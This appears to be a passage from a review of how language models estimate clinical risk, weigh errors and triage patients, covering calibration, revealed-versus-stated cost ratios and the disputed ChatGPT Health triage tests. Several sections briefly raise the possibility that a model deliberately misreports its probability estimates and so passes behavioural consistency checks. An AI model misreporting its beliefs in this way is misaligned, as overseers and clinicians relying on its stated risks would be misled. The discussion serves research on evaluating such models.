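Studies that predict outcomes from hospital records come closer. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a small open-weight model that runs on a laptop and returns probabilities instead of text. Using data from the first 24 hours of a hospital stay, it ranked patients by their risk of dying in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, about as well as a conventional statistical model trained on up to 1,000 local cases (0.902). Yet it behaved like Model C, because its average predicted risk was 31% and only 2.6% of the patients died. On exam questions, the same model's calibration error was between 0.03 and 0.06.

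The team had adapted the model on notes from the same hospital database, which may have inflated its ranking score. The general-purpose model it was built on, Qwen3.5-9B, still scored 0.899, with even worse calibration. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) reports the same pattern for diabetes. Its model, trained on one hospital's records to predict the disease within a year, predicted an average risk of 21% when the true figure was 6%.

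This kind of error is fairly easy to correct. Both teams used *Platt scaling*, which converts each stated probability to log-odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) and applies one rule to all of them:

corrected log-odds = *a* × stated log-odds + *b*.

*a* and *b* are the values that best fit a set of local patients with known outcomes. As long as *a* is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so discrimination does not change. With 50 patients, Lee and colleagues cut the calibration error for deaths from 0.29 to about 0.03. With 200, the error was between 0.01 and 0.06 across their yes-or-no outcomes. Fifty patients is an optimistic rule of thumb, because at a death rate of 2.6% a sample of that size contains only one or two deaths on average.

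The correction must be fitted on the hospital's own patients and on the task in question. When Lee and colleagues fitted a similar correction on exam questions and applied it to diagnostic cases, the calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.11. Corrections of this kind also cannot fix a model that ranks patients badly.

### Whether the model acts on the probability it states

A model could state well-calibrated probabilities and still ignore them when it gives advice. Feng and colleagues found signs that models' probabilities and decisions are only loosely connected. Changing the order of the early findings changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, although the models' probabilities hardly differed between the two orders once the evidence was sufficient.

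Yamin and colleagues devised two tests of the connection between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions, neither of which requires knowing how heavily the model weighs different errors. One checks whether the decision carries any information about the true diagnosis beyond what is in the stated probability. Suppose a model gives 200 patients the same 10% probability of a heart attack, and 20 of them are having one. In separate conversations, it sends 100 of the 200 to hospital and tells the other 100 to stay at home. If the 10% reflects all the model's information about the diagnosis, each group should contain about 10 of the heart attacks. If 17 of the 20 are in the group sent to hospital, something in the patients' descriptions that helps identify heart attacks affected the decision but not the stated probability.

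How heavily the model weighs one kind of error against the other cannot explain such a result. A more cautious model would send in more of the 200, but it would have no way of picking the right ones, and neither would a model that decided at random.

The other test is whether the models' decisions change with the probabilities they state. The models could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. Deferral may well become more common and then less common as the risk rises, so the test can't sensibly require every action to become more common. Yamin and colleagues sort the patients into five groups by stated probability and check whether some fixed set of values for the three actions would make the choices shift steadily toward the actions that are worth more if the patient is ill.

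They proved that a model's answers meet both conditions exactly when some roughly rational decision-maker could hold the stated probabilities and make the same decisions. Behaviour alone therefore cannot justify a stricter test. "Roughly rational" here means that the decision-maker's choices can be somewhat random and that it can weigh the two errors in any way.

The team applied the tests to GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout in four settings. The structural heart disease setting drew on heart tracings and patient records, and the diabetes setting drew on a US health survey. The other two settings, fever in children and crying in children, drew on two probability models built by a paediatric expert. Each setting had 200 patient descriptions, which the team gave to each language model five times.

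All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test, which means the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked. Yamin and colleagues then predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone and from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. The stated probability is therefore a fair summary of what drives the strongest models' decisions, though some reductions were much larger than average, such as 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22.4% for DeepSeek R1 in heart disease.

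The models did better on the second test. Their decisions clearly moved with the stated probability in nine combinations, and the results were compatible with this in six more. The only clear failure was Llama 4 Scout on fever.

Recalibration did not remove the extra information in the decisions. This is expected, because recalibration adjusts every "10%" estimate in the same way, so it cannot distinguish between patients who were given the same estimate.

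Some of the failures may occur even when a model reports its probabilities faithfully. A single stated probability is noisy, as the repeated questions showed, and that noise alone would make a decision from another conversation informative. A model might also be more cautious with some patients than with others. If it sends in more elderly people because a missed illness would harm them more, and elderly people are also more often ill, its decisions will predict the diagnosis even though its stated probabilities are faithful. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell this caution from a hidden belief by looking at behaviour, and they choose to count it as belief. The difference matters to a hospital, which may want this kind of caution.

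A model that passes both tests behaves, on the cases tested, as if it held the probabilities it states. This does not prove much about the inside of the model, because a sufficiently capable model could pass while deliberately misreporting its estimates. Looking for a risk estimate in a model's internal workings, as Liu and Ding's team did for diabetes, provides a separate kind of evidence. The tests also do not check calibration. A model that put every patient's risk at a third of its true value and acted consistently on those figures would pass both tests and still send home people who were having heart attacks.

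## Inferring how a model weighs errors from its decisions

Suppose a model refers every patient whose risk of an emergency it puts at 10% or more, and nobody whose risk it puts at 8% or less. Its decision threshold must lie somewhere between the two figures. Rearranging the threshold formula gives the cost ratio that goes with any threshold *t*:

FN:FP = (1 − *t*) / *t*.

A threshold of 10% corresponds to 9:1 and a threshold of 8% to 11.5:1. The model therefore acts as though a missed emergency were between 9 and 11.5 times as bad as a needless referral. This ratio is its *implied cost ratio*, and if the model has no instructions on how to weigh the errors, it is also the model's *default trade-off*.

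### Why the stated probabilities are needed

The ratio cannot be inferred from decisions alone. A model that advises the man with chest pain to stay home may estimate his risk at 10% and use a ratio of 5:1, or estimate it at 3% and use 20:1. Manski (2004) describes the same problem in economics. In *Measuring Expectations*, he warns that people's observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and he recommends asking people for their probabilities instead of assuming them.

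Using the patients' actual risks instead of the model's estimates can give a badly wrong ratio. Suppose Model D, which understates every risk, weighs missed cases against unnecessary referrals at 10:1. It states a risk of 30% for the highest-risk group and 8% for the next, so it refers only the highest-risk group. These stated risks place the ratio between 2.3:1 and 11.5:1, a range that includes the true value. The actual risks in the two groups are 60% and 20%, which would place it between 0.67:1 and 4:1, far below the true value.

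The range of 2.3 to 11.5 is wide because Model D gives no patient a risk between 8% and 30%. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) examines how much a set of decisions can reveal. It studies *inverse decision theory*, which infers the weights behind yes-or-no decisions and which earlier researchers had proposed for doctors who treat on the basis of a few test results. The number of decisions needed to locate the threshold about doubles when the margin of error is halved, or when the density of cases near the threshold is halved.

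Clear-cut cases alone can't show how a model weighs errors, no matter how many decisions it makes. Any sensible model sends a patient to hospital who is certainly having a heart attack and leaves at home one who certainly isn't, however it weighs missed heart attacks against unnecessary hospital visits. Textbook cases are therefore nearly useless for inferring that weighting, though they may be fine for testing diagnosis.

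A small error in estimating the threshold changes the ratio much more when the threshold is low. Estimating a threshold as 51% instead of 50% changes the ratio from 1:1 to 0.96:1, while estimating it as 1% instead of 2% changes the ratio from 49:1 to 99:1. To infer how a model weighs a dangerous illness, a hospital would need many cases with a low stated risk, and a model that rounds its estimates to the nearest 5% would not give a usable answer.

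### Fitting costs to inconsistent decisions

Real models do not switch decisions cleanly at one probability. A model may refer a patient whose probability of disease it estimates at 7%, send home another at 12%, and defer on a third. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues present a method that can handle this inconsistency.

They assign each model three unknown losses, c_FP for a false positive, c_FN for a false negative and c_defer for declining to decide. As in the threshold formula, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × c_FP for diagnosing the illness and *p* × c_FN for ruling it out, but *p* is now the model's stated probability of illness. The loss for deferring is c_defer whatever the value of *p*.

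A perfectly consistent model would always choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Yamin and colleagues assume only that a lower loss makes an action more likely. They use the *logit model*, a standard tool in economics for analysing choices, in which

probability of an action = exp(−loss of that action / β) / sum of exp(−loss / β) over all three actions.

The number β measures how random the model's choices are. If a patient has a 10% risk of the illness and the costs are 1 for a false positive, 10 for a false negative and 0.4 for deferral, the expected losses are 0.9 for diagnosing, 1.0 for ruling out and 0.4 for deferring. If β is 1, the model defers about 46% of the time, diagnoses 28% of the time and rules the illness out 25% of the time. If β is 0.1, it defers 99% of the time. The fitting procedure searches for the costs that make the model's actual decisions most probable.

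Only the ratios between the costs can be recovered. Multiplying all three costs and β by 10 leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so no set of decisions could distinguish the two versions. The team therefore fixes β at 1 and reports the ratios c_FN/c_FP and c_defer/c_FP.

A model with a ratio of 10:1 may therefore be almost perfectly consistent or quite erratic. To distinguish these cases, the team calculates a *consistency score*. This is the percentage of patients for whom the model chose the action with the lowest expected loss, given the stated probability and the inferred error weights.

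### What the models did by default

The study used the same four tasks (heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying) and the same four 2025 models as the team's tests of stated probabilities. Each model read a short description of a patient and was asked whether it could decide if the patient was likely to have the condition, and then what it would answer if it had to. The team counted a "No" to the first question as deferral.

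In some settings the models almost always deferred, which implied a penalty for deferral close to zero. For example, if the penalty is 0.02 for deferring, 1 for a false positive and 10 for a false negative, deferring is the best choice for every patient with a risk between 0.2% and 98%.

A triage tool that behaved like this would be of little use, but the wording of the question may explain part of the result. The prompt set no penalty for answering "No", and a model given only a few facts about a patient can reasonably reply that it can't decide. Missing information doesn't fully explain the result, because the models became more decisive when Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt, which gave no new facts about the patient.

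The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched each set of costs, averaged over the four tasks. The last two columns cover decisions made with a probability in the prompt and use costs inferred from those decisions.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs it reported for the specific patient | Costs inferred from default decisions | Own estimate in prompt | Reference probability in prompt |
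|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

By default, the inferred error weights accounted for 61% to 82% of decisions. Yamin and colleagues call this consistency substantial but imperfect, which seems fair for the group as a whole.

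However, a model can score high without weighing the errors carefully if it gives nearly every patient the same answer, because some weighting of the errors always makes one answer the best for everyone. This may explain why GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6% on diabetes, far above its scores on other tasks. In the Yamin and colleagues study of stated probabilities, knowing this model's diabetes decisions did not improve predictions of who was ill, as one would expect if the decisions hardly varied. Its lead in the default column is therefore weak evidence that it was the most rational of the four models.

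### The costs that models report

The team obtained the reported costs by asking each model to help design a diagnostic support system and to give what the relative costs of the three outcomes should be. A second version of the question first described a particular patient. For every model, the reported FN:FP ratio was higher than the ratio implied by its decisions. For both versions of GPT-5, the reported cost of deferral was also higher.

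*Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes this kind of gap with two terms from economics. A model's *stated preferences* are the principles it gives in answer to a general question, and its *revealed preferences* are the pattern in its decisions on concrete cases. The two often differ in people as well, partly because people tend to state ideals or whatever sounds acceptable. A company might ask its model how it weighs missed illness and copy the reassuringly cautious answer into the safety documentation, although the model's decisions follow a different rule.

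The evidence for this gap is good for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, but weaker for the others. The inferred costs have an advantage because the team fitted them to the same decisions used to score them. Even so, in four of the 16 combinations of model and task, at least one set of reported costs matched the decisions better. Three of the four involved Llama 4 Scout. On heart disease, the costs it reported for specific patients matched 68% of its decisions, while the inferred costs matched 49.5%. Neither set of costs describes Llama's decisions well. Reported costs can match more decisions than inferred costs because the fitting procedure maximizes the overall probability of the decisions under the logit formula, not the number of exact matches.

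The models were also answering a question about what the costs *should* be. A doctor may believe that a missed heart attack is 20 times as bad as a needless referral, but on a busy night make decisions that imply it is only 5 times as bad. That doctor has not misdescribed anything. The result shows that the models' decisions depart from the costs they recommend. Testing whether the models could accurately describe their own behaviour would need a different prompt.

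The decision prompt may further widen the gap between reported and inferred weights, because the model has to say whether the patient is "likely" to have the condition. A model that takes "likely" literally will answer "Yes" above a 50% probability and "No" below it. Its decisions then imply a ratio of 1:1, even if the same model would send anyone with a 5% risk to hospital.

### Adding costs or probabilities to the prompt

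Yamin and colleagues next told the models the penalty for each outcome and inferred the ratios again from the new decisions. They measured how far the ratios had moved toward the target on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 2:1 to 4:1 is half the distance from 2:1 to 8:1. They counted a model as approximately on target if it had covered between 80% and 120% of the distance. For a model starting at 2:1 with a target of 8:1, any ratio from about 6:1 to 10.6:1 would count.

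The ratios usually moved in the right direction but often missed even this generous target. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to hit it. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tended to fall short, and Llama 4 Scout tended to overshoot. Ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, in 25% with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek R1. This happened more often with the FN:FP ratio than with the ratio for deferral. A hospital that adds an instruction on how to weigh errors and assumes it worked could end up with a model that gives missed illness less weight than before.

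The team also tried giving the models a probability without telling them how heavily to weigh each type of error. The probability was either the model's own earlier estimate or a reference value calculated from the underlying data. Both made the decisions much more consistent, with consistency reaching 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The models could evidently follow a stable rule when they were given a probability.

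When the prompt included a probability, the models followed a different rule. They acted as though deferral were worse, relative to the errors, than it was by default. A hospital that adds a risk score to the prompt to improve the model's estimate may therefore also change the model's trade-off, so it would need to infer again how the model weighs deferral against errors.

### Predicted and actual gains

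If the inferred error weights describe a model usefully, they should predict how much it will improve when someone corrects them. In the triage service with four risk groups, suppose a model estimates the risks correctly and has an implied ratio of 3:1. Its threshold is then 25%, so it refers only the highest-risk group, missing 50 emergencies and making 20 needless referrals. If the hospital's own ratio is 10:1, the total loss is 50 × 10 + 20, or 520. A model that fully adopted 10:1 would refer the top three groups, missing 10 emergencies and making 280 needless referrals, for a loss of 380. Instructing the model to use the hospital's ratio is therefore predicted to reduce the loss by 27%.

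Now suppose the instruction only moves the model to 5:1. The model then refers the top two groups, misses 30 emergencies and makes 100 needless referrals. The loss is 400, and the gain is 23%.

Yamin and colleagues made both kinds of prediction for each model, task and set of target costs, and compared the predictions with the gains they measured. They did the same for prompts that supplied the reference probability.

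| What the prompt supplied | What the prediction assumed | Correlation with the actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Target costs | The model adopts the target costs exactly | 0.56 |
| Target costs | The model uses the costs inferred after the instruction | 0.91 |
| Reference probability | The model uses the new probability and keeps its default costs | −0.26 |
| Reference probability | The model uses the new probability and the costs inferred afterwards | 0.75 |

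The correlation of 0.56 is the most impressive of the four because that prediction uses no data from after the model received the instruction. Models tended to gain more when correcting their weighting of errors to match the target was predicted to help more. The prediction is still rough, accounting for about a third of the variation in gains. Each pairing of model and task also supplies several data points, so the points are not fully independent.

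The figure of 0.91 relies on costs inferred from the new decisions, so it is not a forecast in the same sense. It shows that a shift in costs, with the stated probabilities held fixed, describes almost all of the instruction's effect. So when the first prediction failed, it was mainly because the models had not fully adopted the target costs.

The negative correlation confirms that supplying a probability does more than correct the model's estimate. The settings where better probabilities should have helped most gained, if anything, slightly less than the others. Once the prediction accounts for the change in how the model weighs errors, the correlation rises to 0.75.

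### Noisy or misreported probabilities

All of these results depend on the probabilities the models stated, which vary from one reply to the next. This random variation makes a consistent model look erratic. If a model acts on a fixed threshold of 10% but its stated probabilities vary by a few points, the data will include patients referred at 7% and patients sent home at 12%. This may explain some of the inconsistency in the default decisions. Scores were much higher when the prompt included a probability, which fits this explanation because the team then knew exactly which number the model was given.

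The inferred ratios seem fairly robust to random noise. Yamin and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to every stated probability, and the median default ratios changed by no more than about 2.5%. This is a mild test, since repeated replies already varied by 9 to 11 points. Averaging five replies is a more convincing test because it should remove more than half of the random variation, and it changed the default ratios by less than 2%.

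As another check, the team asked for the probability in a prompt that also stated how harmful each type of error would be. An ideal forecaster would give the same answer, since the harm of missing an illness doesn't affect whether the patient has it. GPT-5's estimates with high reasoning moved by 11 points, little more than their usual variation, but DeepSeek R1's moved by 16 and Llama 4 Scout's by 22. The team then inferred the ratios again from decisions the models made when told about these harms. The median change in the FN:FP ratio was between 0.12 and 0.20 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and 0.59 for Llama. Llama's larger shifts and low consistency score make its ratios the least trustworthy in the study.

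None of these checks would detect a model that consistently misreports its estimates. Suppose a model acts when it estimates the risk at 10% or more, but always states half of its real estimate. It will appear to act from 5%, so its implied ratio will be 19:1 instead of 9:1. Repeating the question doesn't help, because every reply is halved. Yamin and colleagues raise the possibility that training could lead a model to state distorted probabilities. The inferred ratio would still predict the model's decisions from its stated probabilities, but it would be the wrong figure to compare with a doctor's ratio or a clinical guideline.

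### Whether the ratio is a preference

Yamin and colleagues call the inferred costs "revealed preferences", though they acknowledge that their method describes only a model's behavior and not the mechanism behind it. The best argument for the term is that the costs can roughly predict what the model will do under a new instruction, so they capture something about the model beyond the cases used to infer them.

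The argument against the word is that the weights implied by the models' decisions change too easily. Someone with a settled view of how bad a missed heart attack is would not revise it when reminded of their own risk estimate, yet the models' implied weights shifted when they were reminded of theirs. The effect of how a question is asked is a recognized problem in research on models' preferences, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how it affects the difference between stated and revealed preferences.

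Some researchers would also want the choices to have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models chose between tasks, such as longer and shorter versions of the same task, and then had to carry out the one they chose. The diagnoses in Yamin and colleagues' study had no consequences, so by this stricter standard they were only statements of what the models would do.

For someone using a model, the name matters less than how stable the ratio is. The evidence suggests that the ratio depends on both the model and the prompt, so it has to be measured with the prompt that patients or doctors will use, and measured again when that prompt changes.

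### Limits of the four tasks

The tasks are very different from the decisions a triage tool makes. The fever question asked whether a child's temperature reached a set level (99°F by mouth or 100°F rectally), and the crying question asked whether a baby had colic. Missing either one does so little harm that it is hard to say what a good cost ratio would be. Some of the heart disease findings nearly settled the diagnosis. For example, "moderate or greater aortic stenosis", a narrowed heart valve, is itself a structural heart disease. Cases this clear reveal very little about a model's cost ratio. In all four tasks the models chose a diagnostic label with no treatment or referral attached, so the harm from an error was unspecified.

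These ratios should not be applied to other uses, and the four models are also more than a year old. The method is easier to reuse. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin and colleagues applied a version with two actions to emergency triage, where the model had to recommend whether the patient should go to hospital. They tested 18 configurations of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. By default, all of them gave more weight to missed emergencies than to needless referrals, but the difference ranged from moderate to strong, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

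## Finding out why a triage tool missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its advice on how urgently people needed care. It advised waiting a day or two in about half of their emergency cases, and researchers have since disagreed about why. The tool may have misjudged the risk, given too little weight to missed emergencies, or reacted to the way it was asked to answer in the test.

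### What the test found

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. The team ran each of these 60 vignettes (short written cases) in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, and in whether the vignette included obstacles to getting care or a comment from someone close to the patient. The tool had to answer with one of four letters, each for a triage level, and three physicians set the correct level. They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes, and the table gives the results for these clear cases.

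| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

*Under-triage* means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and *over-triage* means recommending more urgent care than the patient needs. The tool under-triaged in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged in 83 of its 128 responses to non-urgent cases (65%), mostly by suggesting an ordinary appointment, and sent none of those patients to the emergency department.

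The 52% comes from 64 responses to only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma scenario accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and the other five were all in the version of the ketoacidosis case that included blood tests. The team also tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the tool under-triaged none of them in 128 responses. Including those responses would lower the miss rate to 17%. Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the tool misses emergencies among its users.

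Comments from friends or relatives also affected the advice. In the borderline vignettes, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses when the patient mentioned someone else's opinion, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious, compared with 8 of 240 without such a comment. Just over half of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care, though some of the comments expressed alarm. The comments had no significant effect in the clear cases, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for the missed asthma attacks.

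### Possible causes and how to tell them apart

The tool's written explanations suggest that its error in the asthma case probably wasn't due to a simple gap in knowledge. One reply correctly described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it because the patient was still speaking in full sentences. The ketoacidosis replies look more like a gap in knowledge. They named the condition but called it early or mild and recommended outpatient care, although ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency.

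A tool can also recognize a warning sign and still underestimate the danger. To check this, a tester could ask it in a separate conversation how likely the patient is to need emergency treatment within two days. If doctors put the risk at 20% and the tool puts it at 1%, the tool's estimate is at fault. The Mount Sinai testers asked only for the tool's confidence in its answer, not for the patient's risk.

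If the tool also puts the risk at 20% and still advises waiting, its threshold must be above 20%. It then acts as though a missed emergency were less than four times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, so the fault is in how it weighs errors. The borderline cases, where the physicians accepted both C and D, hint at this because the tool chose C 72.7% of the time.

The over-triage of mild cases doesn't rule this explanation out. A four-level scale has three thresholds, and errors at each have different consequences. A tool could reasonably recommend an appointment at the slightest doubt, because an unnecessary appointment does little harm, and still require strong evidence before sending anyone to an emergency department.

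The answer format could produce the same pattern if the tool is biased toward the middle of the scale, as Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect. Adding a fifth level, such as "call an ambulance now", would test this. If the tool merely avoids the last option, it should choose D more often. If its threshold for an emergency visit is too high, the extra level should make little difference.

### The dispute over the answer format

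OpenAI objected to the test's design. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company also argued that the tool is meant for conversations in which people ask follow-up questions and add context. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that real conversations would go better, since patients often leave out symptoms.

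Unlike a normal conversation, the prompt required the tool to answer with a single letter, rely only on the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these restrictions in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

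In their first study, from March 2026, five models answered 17 newly written scenarios. The models were right 63.6% of the time under constraints like those in the original test, and 70.1% of the time when they received patient-style messages and could answer freely. The team then ran an asthma case 25 times in each of two answer formats, changing nothing else. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

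This showed that format alone can reverse the advice a model gives in a test, and the team at first concluded that format rather than capability caused the failures. They narrowed that claim after a second study, in which they gave six models the original 60 vignettes, without the variants, in four formats.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | All vignettes: answers in the accepted range | Four emergency vignettes: under-triage |
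|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text now made the models look worse, especially in emergencies, largely because of how the answers fit the scale. For ketoacidosis without blood tests, a typical reply told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the replies into letters, and they often scored replies like this as C. Every free-text "miss" in the four emergency vignettes was a C given to this kind of reply.

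About 60% of all the free-text replies made more urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. These replies defer the decision but give a rule for making it, which the four letters cannot express. Whether this is good advice may depend on whether the patient will test their ketones in the next ten minutes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cannot show how much of the change came from different advice and how much from converting the replies into letters.

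Asthma without test results was the hardest case in every format. The models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt and in none with patient-style free text. The physician who audited the scoring did not accept that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases the tool missed. One auditor can't settle this disagreement, but the two asthma vignettes supplied most of the original misses, so the headline miss rate depends heavily on who is right.

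The replication therefore casts doubt on the 52% as a general measure of AI triage, but it does not explain why ChatGPT Health missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergency vignettes without variants. Most of its misses came from variants that the replication didn't run in this comparison.

### What happens inside smaller models

If format changes a model's answer, it might do so while the model reads the case or when it chooses the answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) investigated which stage was responsible in three small open-weight models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether emergency care was an acceptable answer for a vignette.

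While the models were processing the case, the probe separated these vignettes from the others almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00. Just before the models gave an answer letter, it fell to 0.87 for the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen, which is close to chance. Activity at that point related mostly to the multiple-choice instructions. This suggests that the models encoded the urgency but used it poorly when answering.

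The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest, and it shows a correlation without establishing a cause. The probe's performance fell about as much before free-text answers, so the fall alone cannot explain why the two formats gave different results. Each scenario also appears twice among the 60 vignettes, and the researchers held out only one vignette at a time, so the probe may have partly learned to recognize the scenario. When they altered the internal features most associated with format in the smaller Gemma model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

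A much simpler experiment was more informative. Requiring a letter answer instead of free text lowered the smaller Gemma's accuracy from 71.7% to 55.0% but raised the larger one's from 71.7% to 81.7%. When the team shuffled which letter stood for which recommendation, the smaller model's accuracy rose to 69.8%, almost as high as with free text. Most of its apparent failure came from the way letters were originally matched to recommendations, which any tester can vary without looking inside the model.

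### When the model does not have enough information

A model may also give bad advice because it answers before it knows enough. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests for this problem separately from the others. Its 500 cases, rebuilt from medical conversations and patients' questions, reveal the patient's information in up to three stages. At each stage, the model must choose the correct one of four actions, which include asking for more information. The team tested 11 models on 269 stages, first with the patient's words alone and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table shows how often the models took the correct action.

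| Correct action | Stages | Patient's words alone | With the short instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | 74 | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 49 | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent care | 95 | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 51 | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The models handled urgent cases fairly well once patients had fully described their symptoms. They did far worse when the description was incomplete, and their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment. Someone who reports only dizziness and is told to book an appointment may never mention the one-sided weakness that would have pointed to a stroke.

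These results weaken OpenAI's defence, because a continuing conversation helps only if the model asks the right question or the patient volunteers the answer. However, *CARE-Bench* examines only single replies, not full conversations. GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases and sorted the replies into actions. In a sample of 120 replies, one human reviewer agreed with its sorting 95% of the time and another 85%.

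Test results help different tools in different ways. In ChatGPT Health, adding them reduced over-triage of non-urgent cases from 95% to 34%, but missed emergencies rose from 47% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, cite an evaluation of OpenEvidence, another medical AI service, on the same vignettes. It missed 25% of emergencies when given symptoms alone and none when test results were included. Missing information is therefore a plausible cause of OpenEvidence's failures, but it explains little about ChatGPT Health's.

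Failing to ask for information is also a different fault from failing to use it. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tests the two separately with simulated patients based on emergency department records. Each model first questions the same simulated patient for up to ten rounds, then judges the urgency of a case from a finished conversation that is identical for every model. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, uncovered 68.0% of the available facts, compared with 66.1% for GPT-5.6 and 63.9% for Claude Fable 5. Yet Claude Fable 5 best predicted the urgency level that hospital staff had recorded. A developer who saw only Claude Fable 5's final recommendations might overlook its weaker questioning.

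### Error rates in newer models

Later tests found fewer missed emergencies in most leading models, though the rates still vary widely. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems and had them answer in free text (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Respiratory physicians scored the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes, mostly in March. The table compares their results with those of three models from *CARE-Bench*, tested with the short instruction.

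| Test | Model | Emergencies under-triaged | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Respiratory questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Respiratory questions | Grok 4.1 | 22.0% | 7.3% |
| Psychiatric vignettes | 15 chatbots combined | 5.5% | 45.6% |
| *CARE-Bench* | GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| *CARE-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| *CARE-Bench* | Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 6.0% |

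The rates are not directly comparable between tests. *CARE-Bench* counts same-day care as urgent, so advice to "be seen today" would pass there but fail in the Mount Sinai test. Its over-triage rate is the share of less urgent stages at which the model recommended urgent care, while the other two tests count any reply more urgent than the reference level.

The respiratory figures also contain a small inconsistency. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable advice on 42 of the 50 high-risk questions and under-triaged 4. The remaining 4 cannot be over-triage, because these questions already had the highest urgency level, and at most 2 of them can be replies without a recommendation, because only 2 of its 150 replies lacked one. The counts for the other two chatbots have similar gaps, so the true miss rates may be somewhat higher than published.

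Other specialties show a similar range. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports under-triage in 10% of ChatGPT's replies, 16% of Gemini's and 22% of those from the Chinese chatbot Doubao. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right triage level 89% of the time. They usually recognized emergencies and more often confused routine appointments with home observation. Half of the urology cases were emergencies, so a model that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

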